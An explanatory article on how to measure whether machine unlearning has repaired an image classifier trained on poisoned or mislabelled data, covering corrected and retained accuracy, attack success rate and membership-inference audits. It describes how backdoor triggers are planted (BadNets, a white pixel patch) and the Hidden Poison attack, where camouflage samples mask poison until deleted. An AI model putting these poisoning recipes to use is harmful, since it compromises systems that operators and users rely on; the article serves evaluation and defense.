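# How to measure whether unlearning has repaired a model trained on manipulated data

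## What is corrective unlearning, and what must its evaluation find out?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that chosen training samples no longer influence it. In corrective unlearning, a developer discovers after training that someone had poisoned or mislabelled part of the data, and tries to remove the harm from the model, often knowing only some of the bad samples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) named the problem and proposed a way to score solutions to it.

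### Removing data from a trained model

Deleting a stored record does not undo what a system has already learned from it. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015), which introduced the term "machine unlearning", describes a laboratory colleague who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched for a television show, and Google's recommendation service kept sending the colleague news about it even after he deleted the search from his history.

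Privacy law has been the main motive for research on unlearning. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) cites Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which let people have their personal data erased. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) credits this "right to be forgotten" with starting the field. Repair was also a motive from the beginning, as Cao and Yang listed security and usability alongside privacy. For example, if an attacker adds crafted samples to a malware detector's training data, the operator must remove their effect before the detector is safe again.

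The obvious remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted samples. This is thorough but slow. Retraining Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took Cao and Yang more than a day on a real data set, and the detector stays vulnerable in the meantime. Their method took less than a second. They rewrote the learning algorithm so that it used only a small number of sums over the data. To remove a sample, they subtracted its contribution from each sum and recomputed the model.

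Deep neural networks offer no such shortcut. They memorise details of individual samples. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) explains that the mathematics of their training also makes it hard to trace how any one sample affected the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most unlearning methods for deep networks are therefore approximate. They alter the existing weights, aiming to get close to the model that retraining would have produced.

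Whether unlearning has succeeded depends on why the data had to be removed. When a person withdraws good data, the model usually gets a little worse, and the developer accepts this to protect the person's privacy. When a developer removes bad data, the model should improve on the inputs it got wrong because of that data. Kurmanji and colleagues had already argued that "forgetting" needs a different definition for each application. For privacy, they wanted the model's error on the deleted samples to be no higher than that of a model retrained without them, because a conspicuously high error can reveal that someone asked for a deletion. For removing a bias, they wanted the model never to reproduce the bad labels.

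### Two ways to spoil a training set

Most experiments on repair use one of two manipulations. One plants a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's label whenever a trigger is present. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this on handwritten digits in *BadNets*. They copied some training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner, where the originals are always dark, changed the labels, and trained an ordinary network on the result. Across 90 pairs of true digit and false label, the network's error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while it gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of images with the bright pixel. A user who checked the network only on ordinary digits would have accepted it. In a second experiment, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and their backdoored street-sign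 network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Goel and colleagues (2024) use a simple version of this attack, mainly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. To manipulate an image, they turn 0.3% of its pixels white at the bottom right and relabel it as class zero, whatever it shows.

Interclass confusion swaps labels between two classes without changing the images. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) devised it as a test of unlearning methods in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*. The experimenter picks two classes, such as cat and dog, takes the same number of training images from each, and labels those cats "dog" and those dogs "cat". In the main CIFAR-10 experiment of 2024, half of the cats and half of the dogs change labels, which is 5,000 of the 50,000 images. Half of the images labelled "cat" then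 show dogs, and a model trained on these labels confuses cats and dogs in new images. Even without an attacker, annotators who misread their guidelines can produce the same pattern.

The two manipulations are deliberately different. A backdoor ties one small visual feature to one label, while interclass confusion makes two whole classes harder to tell apart. Goel and colleagues want a repair method to handle both, because a developer who finds bad data may not know what kind of damage it did.

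In *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) sort poisoning attacks by the attacker's aim. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on particular inputs, such as photographs of one person. A backdoor is a special case of targeted poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning, which they call untargeted, lowers the model's accuracy on a wide range of inputs.

### What the developer has found, and what is still in the data

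Suppose a developer has trained a model on 50,000 images, and 500 of them carry the white patch and the false label. Those 500 images are the manipulated set, written $S_m$. The developer finds 100 of them and hands these to an unlearning method; they are the deletion set, $S_f$. The identified fraction is the size of the deletion set divided by the size of the manipulated set:

$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|} = \frac{100}{500} = 0.2$$

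The affected domain, $\mathcal{D}_m$, consists of the inputs on which the manipulation makes the model perform worse. For the backdoor, this means every image that carries the patch, including new ones. For interclass confusion, it means every picture of a cat or a dog, including those that were labelled correctly. The affected domain is much larger than the manipulated set, so a method could correct the model's answers on the 500 training images without removing the rule the model learned from them. In their 2022 paper, Goel and colleagues distinguish memorisation, which is what a model retains about particular training samples, from property generalisation, which is its use of a learned pattern on unseen inputs. People who use a deployed model mostly give it new inputs, so the damage affects them mainly through property generalisation.

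A developer might find only 100 of the 500 poisoned images because large training sets come from millions of web pages, and inspecting every sample carefully costs too much. A practical alternative, which Goel and colleagues treat as the typical case, is to inspect a random subsample rigorously. If the developer checks 10,000 of the 50,000 images and recognises every poisoned one, she will find about 100, so α roughly equals the share of the data she inspected. Because the subsample is random, the poisoned images she finds are representative of those she misses, which Goel and colleagues assume throughout. Their experiments don't cover unrepresentative deletion sets, which could result from a tip-off about a single bad website, or deletion sets that include clean images, which could result from careless inspection.

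She can sometimes use the 100 known images to track down the other 400. Goel and colleagues expect this to work when the manipulation is easy to spot and the known sample is large. But a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and attackers try to make their triggers inconspicuous. Results in learning theory suggest that a small sample may not contain enough information to find a subtle manipulation in data of that kind.

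She may also be unwilling to retrain. Training has already cost a great deal, and people may be relying on a service that she would rather update than withdraw. And if she does retrain, she gets less than she might expect. Retraining without the deletion set means training from scratch on everything except the samples found. In the example that leaves 49,900 images, 400 of which still pair the patch with class zero, and the new model can learn the backdoor all over again. Clean retraining means training from scratch without any manipulated sample, on the 49,500 sound images. If $A$ stands for the training procedure and $S_{tr}$ for the full training set, the two models are

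$$A(S_{tr} \setminus S_f) \quad \text{and} \quad A(S_{tr} \setminus S_m)$$

where the backslash means "with these samples removed". Because the deletion set is part of the manipulated set, the two procedures use the same data only when $S_f = S_m$, that is, when α = 1. At any lower value some manipulated images stay in the training data.

In privacy work, faster methods try to match the result of retraining without the deletion set. That is the right standard there because the deletion requests specify all the data that has to go. It is no longer the right standard for repair if the developer has missed any of the bad data, a point that *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) repeats. The reference for full repair is clean retraining, which leaves out all the bad data. Researchers can do this because they planted the bad samples and know where they all are, but a developer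 who has found only a fifth of the bad data cannot.

### The methods under test

Unlearning methods start from the damaged model and try to improve it with less computation than retraining. Fine-tuning continues training on only the remaining data, which should make the model lose what it learned from the rest. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes gradient ascent as training in reverse, because it changes the weights to increase the model's loss (its error against the given labels) on the deletion set.

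Two other methods use distillation, in which a student network trains on the outputs of a teacher network. SCRUB, by Kurmanji and colleagues, alternates between pushing the student's outputs away from the original model's on the deletion set and keeping them close on the remaining data. *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2023) introduces Bad Teacher, which trains the student to match a randomly initialised network on the deletion set and the original model on the remaining data.

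*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) presents Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD). SSD estimates how much each weight matters to the deletion set and to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the deletion set, without further training.

Fine-tuning, SCRUB and Bad Teacher all treat the remaining data as sound. In the example, it contains 400 poisoned images.

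Unlearning methods vary widely in how much time they save over retraining. In the timings of Goel and colleagues, on a single graphics card, retraining without the deletion set took about 50 minutes, Bad Teacher 33, SCRUB 17, fine-tuning 11 and SSD just under 2. Since 50 minutes of retraining is manageable, the practical reason to develop these methods is to avoid retraining models far larger than the ones in the experiments.

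### The evaluator's two questions

After unlearning, privacy auditors would typically run a membership inference attack, which is used to predict from a model's behaviour whether a given sample was in its training data. A developer who wants a working model needs to test for other things.

The evaluation must first test whether unlearning has repaired the model on the affected domain. In the backdoor case, the model should label a dog with a white patch in the corner as a dog. Checking that it has stopped answering "class zero" is not enough, since a model that answers at random on patched images has also stopped doing that. Goel and colleagues therefore measure corrected accuracy, which is accuracy on the affected domain against the correct labels. An ordinary test set can't measure this in the backdoor case, because none of its images have the patch.

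She also needs to know whether the model's other abilities are intact. A method that shrinks or overwrites weights can remove a backdoor but also reduce the model's ability to recognise unpatched images. Retained accuracy, the accuracy on inputs outside the affected domain, is meant to detect this loss.

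## How are corrected accuracy and retained accuracy defined and computed?

Corrected accuracy and retained accuracy are both ordinary accuracy, the share of inputs that a model labels correctly, but they cover different inputs. The definitions of Goel and colleagues (2024) amount to two conditional probabilities:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}} = \Pr\left[\,h(x)=y \;\middle|\; x\in\mathcal{D}_m\right]$$

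$$\text{Acc}_{\text{retain}} = \Pr\left[\,h(x)=y \;\middle|\; x\notin\mathcal{D}_m\right]$$

Here $h$ is the model after unlearning, $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct label. The pairs $(x,y)$ come from $\mathcal{P}$, the distribution that the model should handle. Each formula gives the probability that the model's answer $h(x)$ matches $y$. The condition after the vertical bar restricts this probability to inputs inside the affected domain $\mathcal{D}_m$ for corrected accuracy, and outside it for retained accuracy.

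The model $h$ comes from an unlearning procedure, $U_{corr}$:

$$h = U_{corr}(M_o, S_{tr}, S_f)$$

The unlearning procedure takes the original model $M_o$, the full training set $S_{tr}$ and the deletion set $S_f$. To compute the scores, an evaluator must also know the affected domain and the correct labels. A developer dealing with a real incident may not know either of these, unlike researchers who planted the manipulation themselves.

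Nobody can test every possible input, so the evaluator takes $n$ test inputs from the affected domain and computes the share of correct answers, where the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\{h(x_i)=y_i\}$$

### Scoring a backdoored model

For a backdoor, the evaluator has to make her own sample of the affected domain. She takes the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which the model never saw in training, and whitens the same bottom-right pixels that the attacker whitened. She keeps the original labels, so a patched image of a dog is still labeled "dog". Then she runs the model on the patched images and counts the answers that match the labels. If 8,800 match, corrected accuracy is 88%. At that score, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so a difference of one point between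 two models is probably not due to the choice of test images.

For retained accuracy, she runs the model on the same 10,000 images without the patch. Because only the patch differs, the gap between the two scores measures how much the patch still affects the model. If the model scores 90% without the patch and 30% with it, most of the backdoor remains. Scores of 61% and 60% would mean that the backdoor is gone but unlearning has damaged the model's general ability to recognise images. She could not tell which of these problems she has from corrected accuracy alone.

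Goel and colleagues put the patch on every test image, including those that already show the attacker's target class. The target is class zero, which in CIFAR-10 is aeroplanes, and 1,000 of the 10,000 test images show them. A model with a fully working backdoor answers "aeroplane" every time and is right about those 1,000, so it scores 10% rather than 0%.

An evaluator could reasonably leave the aeroplanes out, since the attack cannot make the model wrong about them. The same model would then score 0%. If $a_0$ is the accuracy on patched aeroplanes and $a_{rest}$ the accuracy on patched images of the other nine classes, the two conventions are related by

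$$\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} = 0.1\,a_0 + 0.9\,a_{rest}$$

A half-repaired model that classifies every aeroplane and half of the other images correctly scores 55% when the aeroplanes are counted and 50% when they are excluded. The difference shrinks as the repair improves, so it matters most when comparing weak methods. Papers don't always state which images they patched, so it's worth checking the benchmark code before comparing scores from two of them.

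The evaluator also has to choose which images to patch, since patched images have almost no weight in $\mathcal{P}$ if it is the distribution of ordinary photographs. Patching the whole test set gives every class equal weight. But an attacker who cares only about stop signs would use the trigger on stop signs, and average accuracy over all classes could be high even if the model still failed on them. Measuring accuracy for each class separately would show this failure.

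### Scoring a model with two confused classes

For interclass confusion, the test images don't need to be stamped with a trigger, since every cat and dog is already in the affected domain. Corrected accuracy is the model's accuracy on the 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs in the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, and retained accuracy is its accuracy on the other 8,000 images. Any wrong answer on a cat lowers corrected accuracy, whether the model calls it a dog or a frog. With 2,000 images and a score near 80%, the standard error of corrected accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points, three times as large as in the backdoor example.

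The bottom of the scale is also different, at around 50% rather than 10%. With half of the cats and dogs mislabelled, the labels carry no information about which is which. A model trained on them can still identify a picture as one of the two animals, but should do little better than guess between them.

Goel and colleagues (2022) report similar trends for different pairs of classes, but found unlearning hardest when the two classes looked alike. They therefore use cats and dogs on CIFAR-10, and maple and oak trees on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

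Retained accuracy is supposed to stay level, but it can also rise. Goel and colleagues note that bad labels may distort the features a network uses for other inputs. For example, a network trained on mislabelled cats and dogs might also be worse at recognising deer, and would then improve on deer after a good repair. In that case the evaluator has defined the affected domain too narrowly, and some of the benefit appears under retained accuracy.

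Goel and colleagues score the model on new images and also compute its accuracy on the manipulated training images, using the correct labels. The two scores can disagree when the manipulation is small. When they swapped the labels of 50 maples and 50 oaks in CIFAR-100, the model's answers on new tree images hardly changed, so an evaluator with only new images would have found almost nothing to repair. But the model still gave wrong answers on the 100 mislabelled training images after unlearning. For backdoors, the two scores followed similar trends, with higher accuracy on the training images.

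### The target and the threshold

The target for corrected accuracy is the score of clean retraining on the same test inputs, not 100%, because even a model trained only on clean data makes mistakes. Researchers don't need a separate experiment to measure this score, because retraining without the deletion set is clean retraining when α = 1.

Suppose clean retraining labels 88% of patched images correctly. To summarise how much of the bad data a method needs, an evaluator can look for the smallest identified fraction at which the method reaches a set share of the target. With a share of 0.9, this is

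$$\alpha^{*} = \min\left\{\alpha : \text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(h_\alpha) \ge 0.9 \times \text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(h_{clean})\right\}$$

where $h_\alpha$ is the model after unlearning with identified fraction α, and $h_{clean}$ is the model from clean retraining. The bar is 0.9 × 88% = 79.2%. A method that scores 15% at α = 0.5, 60% at α = 0.8 and 82% at α = 0.9 has a threshold of 0.9, so it works only for a developer who has found nine-tenths of the poison. A method that already scores 80% at α = 0.1 has a threshold of 0.1, and is far more useful if its retained accuracy has held. The threshold contains no information about retained accuracy, so a table of thresholds needs a second column for it.

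Goel and colleagues test each method at α values 0.1 apart, which limits the precision of any threshold read from their results. Reporting a single threshold also assumes that scores rise steadily with α. They tune some methods separately at each α, so a method could reach the required score at 0.3 but not at 0.4, and the threshold would not show the failure.

A more serious weakness is that 0.9 is a share of the final score, while the developer wants to know what share of the damage is gone. In the backdoor example, accuracy starts at 10%, and a method that reaches 79.2% has recovered 69.2 of the 78 lost points, or 89%. But if interclass confusion has lowered accuracy on cats and dogs from 80% to 50%, the threshold is 72%, and a method can reach it by recovering only 22 of the 30 lost points, or 73%.

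If a milder manipulation has lowered accuracy from 80% to 75%, the damaged model clears the bar before anyone has done any unlearning. The maples and oaks come close to this case. The score of the damaged model should therefore always stand beside the threshold. An evaluator could instead report the share of lost accuracy that the method recovered:

$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(h_\alpha) - \text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(M_o)}{\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(h_{clean}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{corr}}(M_o)}$$

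This ratio puts backdoors and confused classes on the same scale, with 0 for no repair and 1 for full repair. But it is unstable when the damage is small, because a point or two of noise in the denominator can change it greatly.

Clean retraining is also probably a lower target than training on corrected labels. It discards the manipulated images, which in the main interclass confusion experiment are half of all the cats and dogs. Correcting the labels would allow training on all 50,000 images. *A Cognac Shot to Forget Bad Memories* (Kolipaka et al., 2025) uses a model trained on fully corrected data as its reference for graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers in a citation network. A method that reaches 90% of that model's score may have achieved more than one that reaches 90% of the score of clean retraining.

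### Overall accuracy hides the damage

Developers usually follow a model's accuracy on everything it receives. If a share $\pi$ of the inputs lies in the affected domain, overall accuracy is a weighted average:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{all inputs}} = \pi\,\text{Acc}_{\text{corr}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{retain}}$$

Suppose that 1% of inputs carry the trigger and that retained accuracy is 90.5%, about the level that Goel and colleagues report on CIFAR-10. Before repair the model labels 10% of the triggered images correctly, and its overall accuracy is

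$$0.01 \times 10\% + 0.99 \times 90.5\% \approx 89.7\%$$

After a full repair it labels 88% of them correctly:

$$0.01 \times 88\% + 0.99 \times 90.5\% \approx 90.5\%$$

The attacker has lost control of the model, but overall accuracy has risen by only 0.8 points. A change that small could easily come from a different random seed. A method that achieved the same repair but lost 0.8 points on ordinary images would show no overall gain. On an ordinary test set, where no image carries the patch, $\pi$ is zero, so overall accuracy does not reflect the repair.

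The confusion between cats and dogs is easier to see in overall accuracy, because those two classes make up a fifth of CIFAR-10 images. Raising accuracy on them from 50% to 80% adds 6 points to the overall figure. The same improvement on maples and oaks, two of a hundred classes, adds only 0.6 points.

This also affects how developers tune unlearning methods, most of which have adjustable settings. Developers usually pick the settings that give the best accuracy on held-out validation data. Goel and colleagues warn that this can select a model with little repair when the affected domain is a small part of all inputs.

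### A failed attack is not a repair

Security researchers often measure backdoors by attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. They have to leave the aeroplanes out here, because calling an aeroplane an aeroplane is no success for the attacker. On patched images of the other nine classes, every answer is either correct, the attacker's label, or some other mistake:

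$$a_{rest} + \text{attack success rate} + \text{other mistakes} = 100\%$$

When the attack success rate falls, the model may therefore give more correct answers, or it may make other mistakes instead. The table shows the calculation for four hypothetical models on a test set with equal numbers of images in ten classes.

| Answers on patched images | Attack success rate | Corrected accuracy, all classes | Corrected accuracy, no aeroplanes |
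|---|---|---|---|
| Always "aeroplane" (working backdoor) | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| A random label | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Always "frog" | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| Correct on 88% of each class, mistakes spread evenly | about 1% | 88% | 88% |

The attacker can no longer steer the model that guesses at random, but that model still misclassifies about 90% of patched images. Ranking the four models by attack success rate alone would put the "frog" model first, ahead of the one that works. But corrected accuracy over all classes doesn't distinguish a working backdoor from random guessing, since both score 10%, so a developer who must know whether an attacker can still steer the model also needs the attack success rate.

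*RESTOR* (2024) draws a similar distinction for knowledge. Its evaluation checks whether a model has forgotten what it learned from the unwanted data and whether it has recovered what it would have known without that data. Some popular unlearning algorithms achieved only the forgetting.

For interclass confusion, the counterpart to attack success rate is targeted error, which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is the share of images from the two confused classes that the model assigns to the other class in the pair. If the confused classes are cats and dogs, targeted error includes cats labelled "dog" but not cats labelled "frog". They note that a model guessing at random among ten classes has an error of 90% but a targeted error of only 10%.

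That property made sense for their purpose, which was to detect whether a model still held information from the deletion set. A randomly initialised network holds none, so it should pass such a test even though it is useless. A test that a random network can pass is too weak to measure repair.

Their own experiments show this on a small version of CIFAR-10 with five classes. They deleted all training images of one class and measured how often the model still assigned new images of that class to it. The original model did so 97% of the time. After two earlier unlearning methods, Amnesiac Unlearning and LCODEC, the figure fell to 22% and 20%, but the two models now mislabelled 74% and 80% of all test images. Random guessing among five classes gives an error of 80%, so both methods had reduced the targeted error by almost destroying the model's ability to classify any images.

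### Different purposes, different measures of forgetting

Kurmanji and colleagues put their case for application-specific definitions of forgetting into practice with separate measures for removing bias, resolving confusion and protecting privacy.

For bias, they measure error on the deletion set against the labels it came with, and want this error to be as high as possible. A model therefore scores well by avoiding the old answer, whether or not its new answer is right. In their bias experiments, they selected the deleted images from a single class and did not deliberately mislabel any, so there was no corrected answer for the model to return to.

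For confusion, they adapted the 2022 test and used two measures. The first is the error rate on images from the two confused classes, counting every mistake. Corrected accuracy on the affected domain is 100% minus this rate. The second counts only confusions between the two classes, as targeted error does.

Their results show how much these can differ. They used a five-class version of CIFAR-10 with 100 training images per class, swapped the labels of 50 images in each of two classes, and gave all 100 mislabelled images to the unlearning methods. They then tested on 200 new images from the two classes. The table converts their averages for one network architecture, ResNet, into numbers of images. They report the broad measure as a percentage, but the narrow one appears to be a count, since for the damaged model it is larger than the percentage of all mistakes.

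| Model | All mistakes, of 200 | Confusions between the two classes | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged model | 112 | 92 | 44% |
| Bad Teacher | 95 | 27 | 53% |
| Clean retraining | 48 | 18 | 76% |
| SCRUB | 38 | 20 | 81% |

Bad Teacher reduced confusions from 92 to 27, most of the way to the 18 that remained after clean retraining, but it still mislabelled nearly half the images. About 68 of its 95 mistakes put an image in one of the three classes not involved in the manipulation. This is consistent with the method's use of a random network as the teacher on the deletion set. With a share of 0.9, the threshold is 68.4%, and Bad Teacher's accuracy is well below it.

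SCRUB's lead over clean retraining is uncertain. Kurmanji and colleagues ran each experiment only three times, and on their other architecture clean retraining scored higher, with 81% against SCRUB's 74%. A method can match or exceed clean retraining by chance in an experiment this small, so a slightly higher score doesn't prove a better repair.

Their privacy standard, under which error on the deleted images should not exceed that of a retrained model, conflicts directly with the measure for bias. SCRUB raises error on the deletion set, which suits the removal of bias but can weaken privacy. After SCRUB deleted 100 correctly labelled images of one CIFAR-10 class, a simple membership inference attack could tell deleted images from unseen ones 78% of the time, compared with 54% after retraining without those images and 50% for pure guessing.

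To fix this, they added a step called rewinding. They save a copy of the model after each pass of unlearning, measure the final model's error on held-out images of the same class, and go back to the copy whose error on the deleted images is closest to that figure. The attack's accuracy fell to 59%. If the deleted images were mislabelled, the same step could undo part of the repair, because a copy with a lower error against the false labels gives more of the false answers.

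## What does a privacy audit measure, and why can a damaged model pass it?

A model usually fits its training samples better than it fits new ones, and membership inference attacks exploit this difference. A privacy auditor compares the unlearned model's behaviour on the deletion set with its behaviour on similar samples it was never trained on. If she can't tell the two groups apart, the deleted samples are private again, at least against her attack.

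### From a loss threshold to a test for each sample

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on each sample. The auditor picks a threshold and guesses that every sample with a lower loss was once in the training data. Her true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deleted samples that she flags, and her false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unseen samples that she flags by mistake. When the two groups are equally large, the accuracy of her guesses is

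$$\text{attack accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

If she flags 700 of 1,000 deleted samples and 400 of 1,000 unseen ones, her accuracy is 65%. If she had no useful information, she would flag both groups at the same rate and score 50%.

Accuracy can make a serious leak look small. Suppose she lowers the threshold until she flags only 110 deleted samples and 10 unseen ones. Her accuracy is now 55%, but 11 of every 12 samples she flags were in the training data. Auditors therefore often fix the false positive rate at 1% and report the true positive rate, which is 11% here and would be 1% for a useless attack. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the practical reason that even a few false alarms can be critical in real use.

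Most research on unlearning has used weaker audits. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature and found that the most common attack was a simple classifier that uses only the loss, and that researchers almost always reported its average performance. The paper objects to relying on the average because people who ask for deletion care about the worst outcome for themselves.

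A single threshold also ignores how much samples differ. A model may have a low loss on a typical photograph of a dog whether or not it trained on that photograph, while a low loss on a strange or mislabelled image is much more revealing. Likelihood-ratio attacks handle this by testing each sample separately. The auditor trains many comparison models, usually known as shadow models, some with the sample and some without it. For an audit of unlearning, she also runs the unlearning method on the models that had the sample. She then compares how well the two groups explain the audited model's output $s(x)$:

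$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p\left(s(x) \mid \text{trained on } x \text{, then unlearned it}\right)}{p\left(s(x) \mid \text{never trained on } x\right)}$$

A high ratio suggests that $x$ was in the original training data. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) reports that the standard attack on trained models usually uses 512 shadow models and takes an average of 4.8 hours per sample on CIFAR-10 with one graphics card. An "offline" version needs less computation because it estimates only the distribution for models trained without the sample, but it is less sensitive.

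Audits of unlearning can take far more compute. The version that Kurmanji and colleagues used for SCRUB needs 256 shadow models and 10,000 unlearning runs on each. Grimes and colleagues calculate that this comes to more than 2.5 million runs for every method tested, and they recommend the offline version when that much compute isn't available.

### The standard behind the audit

These attacks are practical checks on a stricter standard, retrain indistinguishability. It requires that nobody can tell unlearned models from models trained without the deletion set. Training involves chance, for example in the initial weights, so the standard compares two distributions of models rather than two individual models. One common way to make it precise uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set of models $W$,

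$$\Pr\left[U(M_o, S_{tr}, S_f) \in W\right] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr\left[A(S_{tr} \setminus S_f) \in W\right] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. Here $U$ is the unlearning method, and $A$ is the original training procedure. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical.

The inequality limits every attack, because an attacker decides whether to flag a sample based on the model he is given. If he flags a deleted sample in 20% of unlearned models but in only 1% of retrained ones, and δ is zero, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ must be at least 20 and ε at least about 3. A successful attack therefore proves that ε is large, but ε could still be large if the attack fails, since a better one might succeed.

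Nothing in the definition mentions correct labels or the affected domain.

### Why the backdoor cancels out

Take the developer who found 100 of 500 poisoned images. To audit the unlearned model properly, she puts the white patch on 100 new photographs, so that both groups contain the same kind of image. For each image she records the model's confidence in the attacker's label, "aeroplane". This confidence has two parts:

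$$s_i = g_i + m_i$$

The first part, $g_i$, is the confidence the model would have if it had never trained on that particular image. The second, $m_i$, is the effect of having trained on it, which is zero for the new photographs. Because the two groups are alike, $g$ has the same average in both, and it disappears when she subtracts one group's average from the other's:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{deleted}} - \bar{s}_{\text{unseen}} = \bar{m}_{\text{deleted}}$$

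The backdoor is in $g$. It raises the model's confidence in "aeroplane" on every patched image, whether or not the model trained on it, so the difference between the groups is the same whether the backdoor works perfectly or has been removed. The audit misses the damage because it measures memorisation rather than property generalisation. A strong backdoor may even make the audit easier to pass. If the model is already 99.9% confident on patched images it has never seen, memorising one can add at most 0.1 percentage points, although attacks that rescale the confidence can detect smaller differences.

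Now suppose she retrains from scratch without the 100 images. She found them by random inspection, so they differ from freshly patched photographs only by chance. Since the new model was trained on neither group, no attack on it can separate them better than guessing, however many shadow models the auditor trains. Retraining also meets the formal standard exactly, with ε and δ both zero. But the new model can still learn the backdoor from the 400 poisoned images she missed. In the 2024 experiments, retraining sometimes failed to remove the damage even when 80% of the manipulated data had been found. Goel and colleagues therefore describe privacy audits as "orthogonal" to corrective unlearning.

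The guarantee for retraining covers only attacks on the final model. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who saved the original model's outputs and compares them with the new model's. A large change on one sample suggests that the developer deleted it. They measured success by the probability that the attack ranks a random deleted sample above a random unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For a decision tree that generalised well, an ordinary attack on the original model scored close to 0.5, while comparing the two versions scored 0.89. Even perfect retraining can therefore expose a deletion, but this attack also tests only whose data was used, not whether the model's answers are right.

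### Comparison samples that do not match

The cancellation depends on a fair comparison. Suppose the auditor compares the 100 deleted images with ordinary test photographs, which have no patch. The retrained model still has its backdoor, so its loss on the deleted images is almost zero when measured against the false label "aeroplane". Its loss on the ordinary photographs is higher because it misclassifies some of them. The attack therefore flags most of the deleted images, and the auditor concludes that the model retains information about images it was never trained on.

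If she measures the loss against the correct labels instead, she gets the opposite result from the same model. A patched image of a dog has a very high loss, because the model classifies it as an aeroplane with high confidence. An attack that looks for low losses flags hardly any of the deleted images, so the privacy protection looks excellent. Both results come from the patch rather than from the model's memory of the images.

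A backdoor can therefore happen to affect the result of a badly matched audit. But an evaluator looking for a backdoor can simply measure corrected accuracy.

In their 2022 audit, Goel and colleagues compare the model's confidence on deleted samples of each class with its confidence on unseen samples of that class. They choose the threshold that best separates the two groups on half of the data and measure the attack's accuracy on the other half. For interclass confusion, they use the confidence in the wrong class for both groups, so a deleted cat labeled "dog" is compared with new cats by the model's confidence that each is a dog. Chance differences between the groups can raise the attack's accuracy slightly above 50% even after perfect unlearning, so they suggest using its accuracy on an exactly unlearned model as the reference.

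A match is impossible when an entire class is deleted, so *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) leaves out experiments that do this. If all the deleted images show cats and the remaining data contain none, an attacker can pick out the deleted images by looking for cats, without using the model.

### Repaired but still recognisable

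A model can also fail the audit after a good repair. Suppose the developer finds all 500 poisoned images, restores their correct labels, and continues training on them until the model gets every one right. If the model learns to ignore the patch, it will also label new patched images correctly. But because it was trained on those 500 images with their correct labels, its loss against those labels is lower on them than on new images with the same patch. An auditor who uses the correct labels can therefore recognise the 500 as training images.

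The table gives invented but plausible scores for four models. Accuracy is against the correct labels, with aeroplanes included.

| Model | Accuracy on deleted images | Accuracy on new patched images | Matched audit | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the 100 found, with 400 missed | 10% | 10% | Pass | No |
| Clean retraining | 88% | 88% | Pass | Yes |
| Taught the correct labels, ignores the patch | 100% | 88% | Fail | Yes |
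| Taught the correct labels, memorised them one by one | 100% | 10% | Fail | No |

The last model has learned 500 exceptions to the rule but otherwise still follows it. Only a test on new patched images distinguishes it from the model in the row above.

The failed audit in the third row doesn't matter to a developer whose only problem is the backdoor. Goel and colleagues set no privacy requirement for manipulated samples. But if an attacker put the patch on private photographs and their owners want them deleted, the developer has to meet the privacy standard as well as remove the backdoor.

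### When exact deletion sets off the attack

Besides leaving existing damage in place, deletion can cause new damage, as *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) showed. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image, the target. He adds poison samples to the training data, which push the model towards the wrong answer on the target, and camouflage samples, which push it back. A model trained on both behaves normally. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the camouflage samples, as a privacy law might entitle him to do. When the developer retrains without them, the poison takes effect.

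The cancellation is easiest to see in a classifier with two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and a linear loss $-y f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's output. For each poison sample $(x, y)$, the attacker adds the same input with the opposite label. The two losses sum to

$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0$$

for every possible setting of the weights, so the pair has no effect on training. Removing one half of the pair releases the other.

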